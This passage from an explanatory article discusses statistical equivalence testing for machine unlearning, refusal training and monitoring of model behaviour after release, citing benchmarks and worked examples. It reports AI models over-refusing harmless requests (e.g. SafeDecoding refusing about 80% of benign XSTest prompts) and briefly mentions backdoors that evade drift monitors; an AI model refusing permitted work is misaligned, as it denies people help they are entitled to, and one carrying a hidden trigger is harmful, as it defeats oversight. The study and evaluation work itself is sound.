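where r and r′ are retrained models and o and o′ are original ones. The treated models have dropped out of the formula. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the retrained models and 0.61 among the original ones. The numerator is −0.01, so the broken models pass. If the two figures were the other way round, the same broken models could fail with enough data. When the forget set is only ten pictures, the original and retrained collections may well be about equally spread out, and the test would then have little chance of catching a broken model.

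This probably isn't why random labelling passed, because the hockey-stick test with ε = 0.1 never distinguished it from the reference but always detected the models retrained for half as long. Random labelling may therefore have come reasonably close to retraining in this experiment. The result doesn't extend to forgetting a whole class, where Habbati and colleagues' treatments used random labels and left the class easy to recover.

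An evaluator can fix the main problem by adding an equivalence bound, Δ. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the treated and retrained models is at least Δ, and the treated models pass only if the evaluator can reject it. A broken model far from the reference would fail, and so would any model tested on too little data. Models retrained with slightly different settings could still pass if Δ were large enough to allow for harmless differences. A single one-sided test is enough because a distance can't be negative.

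With a suitable Δ, the evaluator no longer needs the three-sample comparison. MMD obeys the triangle inequality, so

MMD(T, O) ≥ MMD(R, O) − MMD(T, R)

If the original model is more than 2Δ from the reference and the treated models are within Δ of the reference, the treated models must be more than Δ from the original and therefore closer to the reference. The original model is still useful, as in a three-arm trial, for showing that the evaluation can detect a difference well beyond the margin.

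Choosing Δ is harder for MMD than for accuracy, because few people could say whether a distance of 0.05 matters. The evaluator could measure how far apart valid retrained models are and set Δ somewhat above that, but below half the distance between the original model and the reference. If no value meets both conditions, the evaluation can't distinguish harmless differences in training from a failure to unlearn, and the evaluator needs another endpoint.

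Producing 5,000 models by each procedure is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. A developer with one treated model and a few reference models would have to compare how they answer many prompts. The verdict would then apply to that one treated model. The developer could also run the original and degenerate models on the same prompts with little extra work.

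## Can equivalence tests judge unlearning?

An equivalence test can show that a treated model matches its references on the endpoints an evaluator has chosen. Retrain equivalence is a broader goal because it requires a match on every possible endpoint. Evaluators can't test them all, so they need a short list of endpoints that a badly treated model is unlikely to match in full.

### Forgetting too much can also reveal the data

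Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. One of their scores treats errors in both directions as failures. It uses a *membership inference attack*, which tries to work out whether a model trained on a particular text. A model usually predicts its training texts better than new ones, so they have a lower loss. The evaluator compares the forget set with a *holdout set* of similar texts that the model never saw, and calculates the AUC. Here this is the probability that a random forget text has a higher loss than a random holdout text. For a retrained reference it should be about 0.5, because both sets are new to it. The score is

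PrivLeak = (AUC of treated model − AUC of reference) / AUC of reference

Suppose the reference has an AUC of 0.50. If the original model's AUC is 0.05, its PrivLeak is −90%, and its low loss on the forget texts shows that it has memorized them. A treated model with an AUC of 0.95 has a PrivLeak of +90%, and its abnormally high loss on the forget texts shows that they were deleted. If the texts are medical records of patients with a particular disease, someone who holds a patient's record could use either the low or the high loss to infer that the patient was in the training data, and so perhaps has the disease. Only one of the eight methods avoided severe leakage.

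Lee, Huang and colleagues want PrivLeak to be close to zero but set no margin. It is easier to set a margin for the raw difference in AUC, because PrivLeak divides that difference by the reference's AUC, which makes the scale lopsided whenever that AUC isn't 0.5. If the reference's AUC is 0.60, for example, PrivLeak can range from −100% to +67%.

The benchmark's other scores are one-sided because they reward low memorisation and high performance on retained material. The last two criteria track such scores as the forget set grows or deletion requests accumulate, so they are one-sided too. This is a problem for the Harry Potter books, where the retain set consists of fan-wiki articles about the series. A retrained model would learn a good deal about Harry Potter from those articles, but under the benchmark a treated model should be unable to answer questions about the books. An evaluator could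 fix this by requiring each score to be within a margin of the reference model's score.

### A matching average can hide opposite errors

Suppose a reference model has a 40% chance of answering each forget question correctly. A treated model has a 75% chance on half of the questions, which the treatment barely affected, and a 5% chance on the other half, so its average is also 40%. On 2,000 questions, the 90% interval for the difference in averages would run from about −2.5 to 2.5 points. The treated model would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, even though its chance of answering correctly differs from the reference's by 35 points on every question.

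PrivLeak has the same weakness. If half of the forget texts have a lower loss than every holdout text and the other half have a higher loss than every holdout text, the AUC is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. The privacy score is then perfect, although anyone who could measure the loss on a forget text could tell it from a holdout text.

Drug statisticians separate *average bioequivalence*, where two products give the same average blood level, from *individual bioequivalence*, where each patient could also switch products without much change. A copy that half of patients absorb too well and half too poorly could meet the first standard and fail the second. If d is the treated model's chance of a correct answer minus the reference's on one question, then

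average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

A test of averages checks only the first term on the right. For the half-and-half model, that term is zero and the variance is 35², or 1,225.

One reply per question isn't enough to measure this variance. If replies are independent, the half-and-half model and the reference would differ in whether they answered correctly on 48% of the questions, the same rate as two references. The evaluator has to collect perhaps 20 replies to each question or read the probabilities directly. Two references will also differ somewhat on individual questions, so the evaluator should compare the gap between the treated model and a reference with the gap between two references.

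In the NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou and colleagues compared the models one photograph at a time. They recorded how confident 512 treated and 512 retrained models were in the correct age group, then looked for the rule that best separated the two sets. Some rules used one threshold and others used two, since the treated models' confidences can cluster in the middle of the retrained models' range. The better the separation, the fewer points the unlearning method earned for that photograph. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel, because the rules detect both.

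The results often conflicted with the accuracy gap, which is the difference in average accuracy on the forget set and probably the most common measure in the field. Several methods had similar accuracy gaps but very different scores in the photograph-by-photograph comparison.

Even an average of such scores can hide a few people whose data are unusually easy to detect. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore targeted vulnerable examples in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*. They ran one attack to tell whether a model had unlearned an example or never trained on it, and another to tell whether an output came from a treated or a retrained model. For a method based on gradient ascent, they recognised at least 20% of the targets in two image sets and up to 54% of chosen seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, with a false alarm rate of 1%, at which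 guessing would catch only 1%. They also found that tests on randomly chosen examples understated the leakage.

Sometimes the original model already does almost exactly what the right target for an example requires. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* studies models that predict the formation energy of crystals. It covers 200 separate single-record deletions, with a retrained reference for each. The table gives the paper's medians.

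| Treatment | Squared error on the deleted record, relative to the reference | Error on other test crystals, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 1.65 | 1.01 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 3.08 | 1.08 |

Someone who took higher error as a sign of better forgetting would choose gradient ascent, which left the model furthest from the reference. The original model, with no treatment, was much closer. It would pass with any reasonable margin, because removing one crystal changes little when similar crystals remain. This endpoint therefore can't show that a treatment worked.

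Comparing errors also discards their direction. If the true energy is −2.0 and the reference predicts −1.9, a treated model that predicts −2.1 has the same squared error, although the two predictions are 0.2 apart. An evaluator should compare the predictions directly.

### Reading ε as a margin

Instead of choosing endpoints, a developer can try to limit every possible difference at once. A procedure achieves *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set S of possible models,

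P(treated model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same holds with "treated" and "retrained" exchanged. This is the tolerance from the hockey-stick test, with a small extra allowance δ. Exact unlearning has ε = δ = 0.

ε works as a margin on the ratio of two probabilities. To see what it means for a single score, suppose the references' average score is q, as a proportion, and δ is zero. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence* proves that the treated models' average score must then lie between

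max(q e^(−ε), 1 − (1 − q) e^ε) and min(q e^ε, 1 − (1 − q) e^(−ε))

For references that average 40%, this gives the following ranges.

| ε | Scores the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38.0% to 42.1% |
| 0.11 | 35.8% to 44.7% |
| 1 | 14.7% to 77.9% |
| 5 | 0.3% to 99.6% |

A 5-point margin on this score corresponds to an ε of about 0.11. The guarantee is much stronger than a passed test because it also covers every other endpoint, but at ε = 5 it allows almost any score. It applies to the whole range of models a procedure can produce, so a particular treated model may still be an unlucky draw.

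Some definitions have the further problem that they would accept an untrained network. The one Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo use in their work on audits does so because it lets the treated models match *any* procedure that uses only the retain set. Ribero and colleagues' broader null hypothesis would also accept an untrained network. The competition's definition rules this out by specifying the original training algorithm.

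### Why an audit can refute a claim but not prove one

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) estimates a lower bound on ε. The auditor divides the candidate forget data into batches and picks half of them at random. A model trains on the chosen batches and the retain set, then unlearns the chosen batches. The auditor examines the treated model and guesses which batches it trained on. After exact unlearning, half of the guesses would be right on average.

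If two treated models are each within a factor of e^ε of the same reference, they must be within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. This limits how well anyone can tell which batches each model had trained on. If an auditor does much better over many runs than the limit for a small ε, ε must be larger. The null hypothesis is that ε is no larger than some value. Rejecting it at the 5% level makes that value a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

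Such a bound can show that a claim of unlearning is false. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited one method that updates the weights using the curvature of the loss. The method has a proof of (ε, δ)-unlearning, but the proof assumes a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, which neural networks don't have. When they applied the method to an image classifier, they found that ε was at least 142.5. With gradient ascent, it was at least 79.5.

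A low bound is much harder to interpret. For "model clipping", a method whose proof does cover neural networks, the bound stayed near zero even when the team set the target ε to 100,000, a guarantee so weak that it allows practically anything. The bound doesn't show whether model clipping forgets far better than its proof requires or the auditor guessed poorly.

This audit could not have produced a large bound. It used six batches and 100 runs, and by the team's formula, an auditor who guessed every batch correctly in every run would have obtained a bound of only about 3.2. The audits that produced the high figures used 4,500 batches. Sarmasarkar and colleagues sensibly chose larger batches for model clipping because it leaves weaker traces, but the gap between model clipping's bound and the others partly reflects the audits' different designs.

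The bound also depends on the amount of data. In a simpler audit with ten runs, the bound would have been zero even if the attacker had never made a mistake. Treating a low bound as proof of unlearning would therefore reward a developer for testing less, just as treating a non-significant difference as proof does.

Showing equivalence would require an *upper* bound on ε, and sampling can't provide one for every possible outcome. Suppose the treated models reveal a patient's name once in a million replies and the retrained models once in a billion. The ratio of the two rates is 1,000, so ε must be at least 6.9 if δ is zero. Yet 100,000 replies from each would probably contain no leak. Ruling out every such difference requires a mathematical proof. With data, an evaluator can show closeness only on endpoints named in advance.

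Attacks can also find differences that have nothing to do with unlearning. Suppose an attacker looks at a retrained model and labels 60% of the forget images as "forgotten" but 50% of a test set, because the forget images are easier. The attacker seems to have a 10-point advantage, though the model was trained on neither set.

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this bias with the *SWAP test*. The evaluator repeats the experiment with the forget and test sets exchanged, so a second model is trained on the former test set and then unlearns it. Retraining gives the same kind of model both times because the retain set hasn't changed. The attacker's advantage against the retrained model is +10 points in one run and −10 in the other, which averages to zero. Tu and colleagues warn that just subtracting the attack's result on a retrained model,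 which is close to what PrivLeak does, can give misleading scores.

Their unlearning quality score is 1 minus the advantage. On CIFAR-10, retrained models scored 0.993 and untreated ones 0.587, partly because the attacks were weak. Preserving 90% of that difference would require a score of at least 0.952. The best of the six treatments, selective synaptic dampening, scored only 0.888. As in an audit, a weaker attack would have raised all six scores.

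A small ε does limit the advantage. Tu and colleagues prove that when δ = 0, the advantage is at most 2 × (1 − 2/(e^ε + 1)). This limit is 11 points for ε = 0.11, but when ε is above about 1.1, it exceeds 100 points and no longer constrains the advantage.

### Comparing whole answers

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compare everything the two models might say in reply to a question. Their measure, FADE, is

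FADE = E over x from R [log(R(x)/T(x))] + E over x from T [log(T(x)/R(x))]

where R(x) and T(x) are the probabilities that the reference and the treated model give to the answer x, and E is the average over answers drawn from the model named. The first term is large if the treated model almost never gives an answer that is common for the reference. The second is large if the treated model often gives answers that the reference almost never would, such as a remembered fact or gibberish. Cho and colleagues estimate both by drawing 100 answers per question from each model.

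Apart from sampling error, neither term can be negative for any question, so errors in opposite directions on different questions add up instead of canceling. If the evaluator records only whether each answer is right, FADE is 0.002 for a model that scores 42% on every question when the reference scores 40%, and 0.71 for the half-and-half model.

Cho and colleagues used the distances between three retrained models with different seeds as a baseline. They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, and none came near that baseline. With gradient ascent, FADE rose as unlearning went on. One question asks for the profession of an invented author's father. The three retrained models gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. All five unlearned models gave it a probability of around one in a billion or less, so they had lost a common wrong guess along with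 the fact.

Cho and colleagues also tested image generators that were supposed to forget a painter's style. The usual score is the share of pictures requested in Van Gogh's style that a separate classifier does not recognise as Van Gogh.

| Model | Not recognised as Van Gogh | FADE from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 108.2 |
| Second retrained model | 99% | 1.9 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
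| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |

Two unlearning methods, ESD and EDiff, each score within one point of the retrained model on the classifier, and would pass an equivalence test on that score. But as measured by FADE, both methods moved the model further from the retrained model. The retrained models produced pictures in a consistent but wrong style, whereas the models treated with ESD and EDiff produced pictures with hardly any style. If a user got such pictures only when asking for Van Gogh, they could guess what the developer had removed.

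FADE has no upper limit, and a single answer to which the treated model gives almost no probability can dominate the score. FADE is therefore more useful for recognising a close match than for ranking bad ones. For image generators, Cho and colleagues have to approximate the probabilities from how well each model removes noise from a picture, so those figures are less certain.

### A protocol for one fine-tuned model

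In this hypothetical case, a company has fine-tuned a chat model on documents from many clients, and one client withdraws 1,000 of its documents. The company used those documents only for fine-tuning and still has the model checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

The evaluator first writes down the training recipe, the questions, the endpoints, the rule for each margin and a 5% error rate. The company then repeats the fine-tuning seven times without the withdrawn documents, using a different seed each time. Six of these models are the references, and the seventh is a control. The evaluator tests the original model and the references, calculates the margins, and only then looks at the treated model.

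There are four endpoints, and the treated model must pass on all of them:

- **Accuracy on forget questions.** The model writes its answers, and half of the questions use the documents' own wording. This matters because Cho and colleagues found a model that had moved closer to its reference on paraphrased answers but still recited the originals.
- **Membership.** The AUC compares the withdrawn documents with similar ones the model never saw.
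- **FADE on the forget questions.** This covers individual questions and catches gibberish and refusals.
- **General ability.** A non-inferiority test is enough.

For the first three, the margin is about a tenth of the difference between the original model and the references. For general ability, the evaluator judges a 2-point loss tolerable. The table shows the protocol applied to the half-and-half model.

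| Endpoint | Original model | References | Allowed | Treated model, 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget questions | 95% | 40% | 35% to 45% | 37.7% to 42.3% | Pass |
| Membership AUC | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.52 | Pass |
| FADE | 44 | 4 (from each other) | Below 8 | 19 to 23 | Fail |
| General ability | 65% | 65% | Above 63% | 63.6% to 65.8% | Pass |

The verdict is "not equivalent" because the whole interval for FADE is above the limit. An interval from 6 to 10 would have been "inconclusive". The evaluator should publish all four intervals whatever the verdict.

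The first interval allows for seed noise. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the choice of questions adds an error of 0.8 points, the standard error with six references is √(2²/6 + 0.8²) = 1.14 points. Using the t distribution for six references raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.015, so the interval extends 2.3 points on either side of the estimate.

The results count only if the controls behave as expected. The original model must be clearly outside the limits on the first three endpoints. A copy of a reference model made to produce gibberish on a quarter of the forget questions must fail. The seventh retrained model should pass, but a single run can fail by chance. It would pass the accuracy test about 76% of the time with seed noise of 2 points, and about 98% of the time with 1 point. The evaluator should estimate this probability before the test.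 If it is low, a failure by the treated model is weak evidence against the treatment, and the company needs a more stable recipe.

One objection to the protocol is that a company that has retrained seven models could simply release one of them. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly argue that an approximate method is pointless if each use requires an evaluation that takes more compute than retraining. They suggest letting one evaluation cover many uses, which would need strong evidence that the method performs equally well on new forget sets. The company could run the protocol on a random sample of deletion requests and use the approximate method alone for the rest. A high pass rate would support using the method for similar requests, but it would not certify any individual untested model.

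### What the protocol would miss

A treated model could pass all four tests and still hold traces of the documents in its internal activity, which representation probes might find. With further training, it might also relearn the forgotten material faster than a reference model would learn it. The protocol measures behaviour before such training, so it can't rule this out.

A test of the average FADE can also miss a few badly protected documents. If 10 of the 1,000 documents had a FADE of 200 and the rest had a FADE of 4, the same as the references, the average would be about 6, below the limit of 8. The evaluator could set a separate limit for documents chosen beforehand as especially vulnerable, such as those with unusual names or numbers. But the test would probably still miss a secret that appears once in a million replies, or only in response to a prompt nobody tried.

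## Can they judge refusal training?

Refusal training adds a policy and removes no data, so the developer has no forget set to leave out when retraining a reference model. The developer could leave out the examples that taught the model to refuse, but the retrained model would then answer harmful requests just as the original did before refusal training. If a refusal-trained model matched that reference on harmful requests, the training would have failed. Refusal training therefore needs another baseline, as Yoon and colleagues argue.

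An equivalence test is the wrong tool for harmful requests, because the developer wants refusal training to change how the model responds to them. But the training should leave answers to harmless requests about as useful as before, which a non-inferiority test can check.

### What to compare the treated model with

For harmless requests, the natural reference is the model before safety training. It differs from the treated model only in the training under test, and the developer often has it already. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which might work as the reference. However, the treated model can inherit the reference's faults. If the reference refuses a fifth of harmless requests, a treated model that does the same will pass the test.

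Human labels avoid this problem, because people can decide what a model should refuse without consulting a model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) includes 15 requests about proteins that any well-aligned model should refuse. Each involves a high-risk organism or toxin, aims to make something more harmful, asks for a procedure, has no defensive or medical purpose, and is specific enough for independent reviewers to agree on. The team expected models to refuse at least 95% of the time, but only eight of 19 did, and three each refused only one of 75 attempts. Labels work well for such clear cases, but people disagree about requests near the boundary, and a company's policy on them may change.

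System cards mostly compare a model with an earlier release. This shows customers what will change, but small losses can accumulate from one release to the next. Scores from different dates also may not be comparable. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so an evaluator should rerun the old model alongside the new one.

The cards also show why such comparisons need a margin. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "perform similarly to our previous models" on several kinds of sensitive prompt, which could mean a difference of half a point or five points. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful image requests but that the drop is "not statistically significant". As with TOFU's forget quality, a non-significant result doesn't show that the difference is small.

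A sensible arrangement uses all three. People label the requests as harmful or harmless, the model from before safety training is the reference for both groups, and the last few releases provide a further check.

### Refusing everything gives a perfect score

Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply. The requests are often disguised by a jailbreak. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

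Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, describe a real method that moved a model a long way in this direction. They compared their own method, SafeInfer, with an earlier one, SafeDecoding. Both change how a model chooses its words as it writes. SafeDecoding raises the probability of words that begin a safety warning. Neither is refusal training, but evaluating them raises the same problem. The team applied both to Llama-2-7b-chat, which already had safety training, and tried five kinds of jailbreak on two sets of harmful requests. They measured false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, like a question about killing a computer process.

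| Version of Llama-2-7b-chat | Attack success rate | False refusals on XSTest | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29% to 68% | 17.8% | 46.9% |
| SafeDecoding | 5% to 22% | 80.3% | 45.7% |
| SafeInfer | 0% to 7% | 20.1% | 46.5% |

SafeDecoding greatly reduced attack success and lowered the model's MMLU score by only 1.2 points, so it would pass a utility floor based on MMLU. But it also left the model refusing four out of five harmless prompts. *SafeDecoding* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that the model remained useful on benign tasks, as measured by two general benchmarks. Both results may be right, since few everyday requests look dangerous.

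The 80.3% calls for caution, partly because Banerjee and colleagues ran SafeDecoding as a rival to their own method. They could not reproduce it on a second model because they didn't know what data its developers had used. They also write that they counted only "full compliance" as refusal, which would reverse the result. They presumably meant full refusal, because they describe the change as a significant increase in "over-safety". Banerjee's doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2025), reprints the figures with the same wording.

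SafeDecoding would clearly fail a non-inferiority test. With 250 prompts per model, the 90% interval for its rise in false refusals runs from about 57 to 68 points. For SafeInfer, the interval runs from −3.5 to 8.0 points, so the test would be inconclusive with a 5-point margin, although Banerjee and colleagues call the increase slight. SafeInfer's attack success rate may also make it look somewhat safer than it is, because the team built the method with examples from HarmEval, one of the two sets of harmful requests. On the other set, its rate was still 7% or less.

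### False refusals in current models

According to Weidener and colleagues, XSTest was the first benchmark devoted to false refusals. It has 250 handwritten prompts. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts, compared 32 models, and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six current models 7,664 prompts from ten benchmarks in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two AI judges from other companies both called it one. The table gives some of the refusal rates. Its first three benchmarks contain harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

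| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

XSTest is now too easy to show much difference between models. Haiku 4.5 refused four of its prompts and Opus 5 refused one, so Haiku would easily pass a non-inferiority test against Opus with a 5-point margin. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Haiku's refusal rate was 27 percentage points higher than Opus's. An evaluation of false refusals also needs assay sensitivity. The evaluator can check for it by including a model known to be over-cautious and confirming that it fails.

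The Opus 5 figures leave out requests that never reached the model. Anthropic's filter, a separate classifier, blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 34.6% of the HarmBench ones. Across all the prompts, about half of Opus 5's refusals came from this classifier. If an evaluator tested an original and a treated model behind the same filter, the blocked prompts would give identical results for both and make the two look more alike. To judge the training, the evaluator should therefore turn the filter off, as OpenAI does in its safe-completion tests. A separate test should cover the finished product with the filter on. In the 15-request control by Weidener and colleagues, all the refusals from Anthropic's models came from a filter, so their perfect scores provide little evidence of how well the models themselves had learned to refuse.

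Weidener and colleagues' main benchmark has 47 groups of three protein-design requests. Within a group, the task stays the same and only the target changes: first an ordinary human protein, then one from a dangerous pathogen, then a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The 19 models refused from under 1% to about 95% of these requests. To measure whether a model refuses the right ones, the team used Youden's J, which is the refusal rate for the most dangerous targets minus the rate for the ordinary ones. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement on the dangerous targets, presumably because it refused more ordinary requests.

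J is a better guide than the refusal rate, but it has two weaknesses as a pass rule. J is 0.5 both for a model that refuses half of the dangerous requests and none of the ordinary ones, and for a model that refuses all of the dangerous requests and half of the ordinary ones. A model also scores higher on J by refusing every request about a dangerous target, even though the requests in the main benchmark have a legitimate research purpose.

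### Two tests, and both must pass

A better rule tests the two goals separately. The treated model must be superior to the original on harmful requests and non-inferior on harmless ones. As with TOST, each test can use the 5% level without correction. OpenAI makes a similar claim for GPT-6 Astra, calling it a "Pareto improvement" over earlier models, but such a claim needs margins and intervals before it can serve as a test.

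Statistical significance is too weak a standard for harmful requests. With 1,000 requests per model, a fall in harmful replies from 40% to 36% would be significant, but the model would still be dangerous. The evaluator should set a minimum improvement in advance, and perhaps also a maximum rate of harmful replies to the worst kinds of request.

The evaluator should count useful answers to harmless requests, not just refusals. A model that writes gibberish gives no harmful replies and never refuses, so it would pass both the test on harmful requests and a test on harmless requests that counted only refusals.

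In an invented example, the original model gives harmful replies to 40% of harmful requests. It fails to give a useful answer to 1% of plainly harmless requests and 10% of borderline ones, which are harmless but look dangerous. One developer trains it carefully, and the three rates become 8%, 1.5% and 12%. Another makes it over-cautious, and the rates become 3%, 2% and 35%. The evaluator uses 1,000 harmful requests, 2,000 plainly harmless ones and 2,000 borderline ones. The table shows 90% intervals for the change in each rate from the original model, in percentage points.

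| Model | Fall in harmful replies | Rise in useless replies, plainly harmless | Rise in useless replies, borderline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Required* | *Above 20* | *Below 2* | *Below 5* | |
| Carefully trained | 29.1 to 34.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Passes |
| Over-cautious | 34.3 to 39.7 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 22.9 to 27.1 | Fails |
| Refuses everything, or writes gibberish | 37.5 to 42.5 | 98.6 to 99.4 | 88.9 to 91.1 | Fails |
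| Original, tested again | −3.6 to 3.6 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.6 to 1.6 | Fails |

The over-cautious model would pass if the evaluator used only plainly harmless requests or mixed in just a few borderline ones. The borderline set also has to be large, because the carefully trained model has a 92% chance of passing with 2,000 borderline requests but only a 28% chance with 250, the size of XSTest.

One reply per prompt may not be enough when a model is near the boundary between refusing and answering. Jordan took the harmless prompts each model had refused once and gave them to it four more times. Between 2% and 15% of those prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers. Several replies to each prompt would give a steadier estimate.

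People disagree about whether a model should answer some requests, such as a biologist's question about a regulated toxin. If labellers split evenly on these requests, neither more refusals nor fewer would clearly be better. An ordinary equivalence test is useful here because, with an approved earlier release as the reference, it can show that the model's refusal boundary has not moved by more than a set amount in either direction.

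### When the judge is wrong

Evaluators usually leave the marking to another AI model or a program that looks for typical phrases. Suppose the judge recognises a share s of real refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other replies. If s and f are the same for both models, then

observed difference = (s − f) × true difference

If the original model refuses 10% of borderline requests and the treated model refuses 17%, the true rise of 7 points should fail a test with a 5-point margin. But with a judge that has s = 0.50 and f = 0.05, the measured rates would be 9.5% and 12.7%. With 2,000 requests, the interval for the difference runs from 1.5 to 4.8 points, so the treated model passes.

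The same kind of error would hurt the developer on harmful requests. If the judge of harm missed half of the harmful replies and had the same false alarm rate, the carefully trained model's 32-point improvement would shrink to about 14 points, short of the required 20. Developers therefore have much more reason to fix a poor judge of harm than a poor judge of refusals.

An s of 0.50 is plausible for phrase matching. Across all prompts, a program that looked for typical refusal phrases at the start of a reply put Opus 5's refusal rate at 7.0%, while Jordan's two AI judges put it at 11.5%. If the judges were right, the program missed at least 39% of the refusals, because Opus 5 tends to open them conversationally. For GPT-5 mini, the program's rate was higher than the judges', 32.8% against 20.9%, because that model often starts with a refusal phrase and then answers. The gap between the two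 models was therefore 26 points according to the program and 9 according to the judges. Errors that differ between models can exaggerate a difference as well as hide one, and refusal training may well change the style of a model's refusals.

In a real comparison of this kind, *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B refused 1.33% of 913 OR-Bench-Hard prompts and that a version with added safety measures refused 1.86%. If we assume the samples are independent, the upper end of the 90% interval for the increase is 1.5 percentage points, so the modified model would be non-inferior with a 2-point margin. But the paper's refusal detector only measures how closely the start of a reply resembles a stock refusal. If it missed half of each model's refusals and had no false positives, the upper end would be 3.0 points and the result would be inconclusive.

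High overall agreement with people does not rule this out. Banerjee and colleagues found that their GPT-4 judge agreed with human experts on more than 93% of replies, and Jordan agreed with the two AI judges on 91% of a sample of 100. But the errors tend to fall where the test is most sensitive. Weidener and colleagues compared phrase matching with a panel of three AI judges on 150 replies, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase matching missed.

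An evaluator can correct for such errors by having people mark a random sample of replies from both models, without knowing which model wrote them, and estimating s and f for each model. If s and f are the same for both models, the evaluator divides the observed interval by s − f. In the example with the 7-point rise, the interval of 1.5 to 4.8 becomes 3.4 to 10.6, and the false pass becomes an inconclusive result. The corrected interval should be even wider, because s and f are estimates. The people should mark mostly borderline replies, since estimates from easy cases would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

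### Watching for changes after release

A model that passes may change later, for example when the company fine-tunes it for a new task. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that an auditor can run continuously. The auditor gives the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most a tolerance ε.

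The test works like a series of bets against this hypothesis. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the scores of the approved and current models. φ is a small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts to find a pattern that separates the two. If the models are within the tolerance, no way of betting can be expected to make money. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks at the results. An ordinary test would lose this protection if the auditor kept checking it and stopped at the first significant result.

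Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training. With ε = 0, the test detected even the least changed versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it raised false alarms less than 4% of the time. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks and set ε to 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the model's sampling settings. The test detected all five versions. One of them differed more from the original in toxicity than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

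The test controls false alarms, the error that matters to a company that doesn't want to investigate every harmless update. It doesn't limit the chance of missing a real change, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model has stayed the same, which would require an equivalence test.

The test can also tolerate changes larger than ε. If the score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, the distance is nearly equal to the difference in refusal rates, so ε = 0.05 corresponds to a margin of about 5 points. Suppose the approved model refuses 10% of borderline requests and the current one 35%. With the best possible bets, the wealth grows by about 4% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 76 prompts. But if the current model refuses 17%, the wealth tends to shrink whatever the bets, because dividing by e^ε at every step removes more than the bets add. In this example, the test would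 seldom detect a rise to less than about 27%. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any change beyond ε, but the proof assumes that the network finds bets that make the wealth grow, and for modest changes such bets may not exist. An auditor should therefore simulate the test beforehand to see which changes it would detect at a given ε.

To monitor refusal training, the auditor needs one stream of harmful prompts and another of borderline harmless ones. An alarm on either would start an investigation, so the two false-alarm risks add up, and each stream should have a threshold of 40 instead of 20 to keep the total risk at 5%. Richter and colleagues warn that even then, the method is not designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger.

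## Can they judge the removal of dangerous capabilities?

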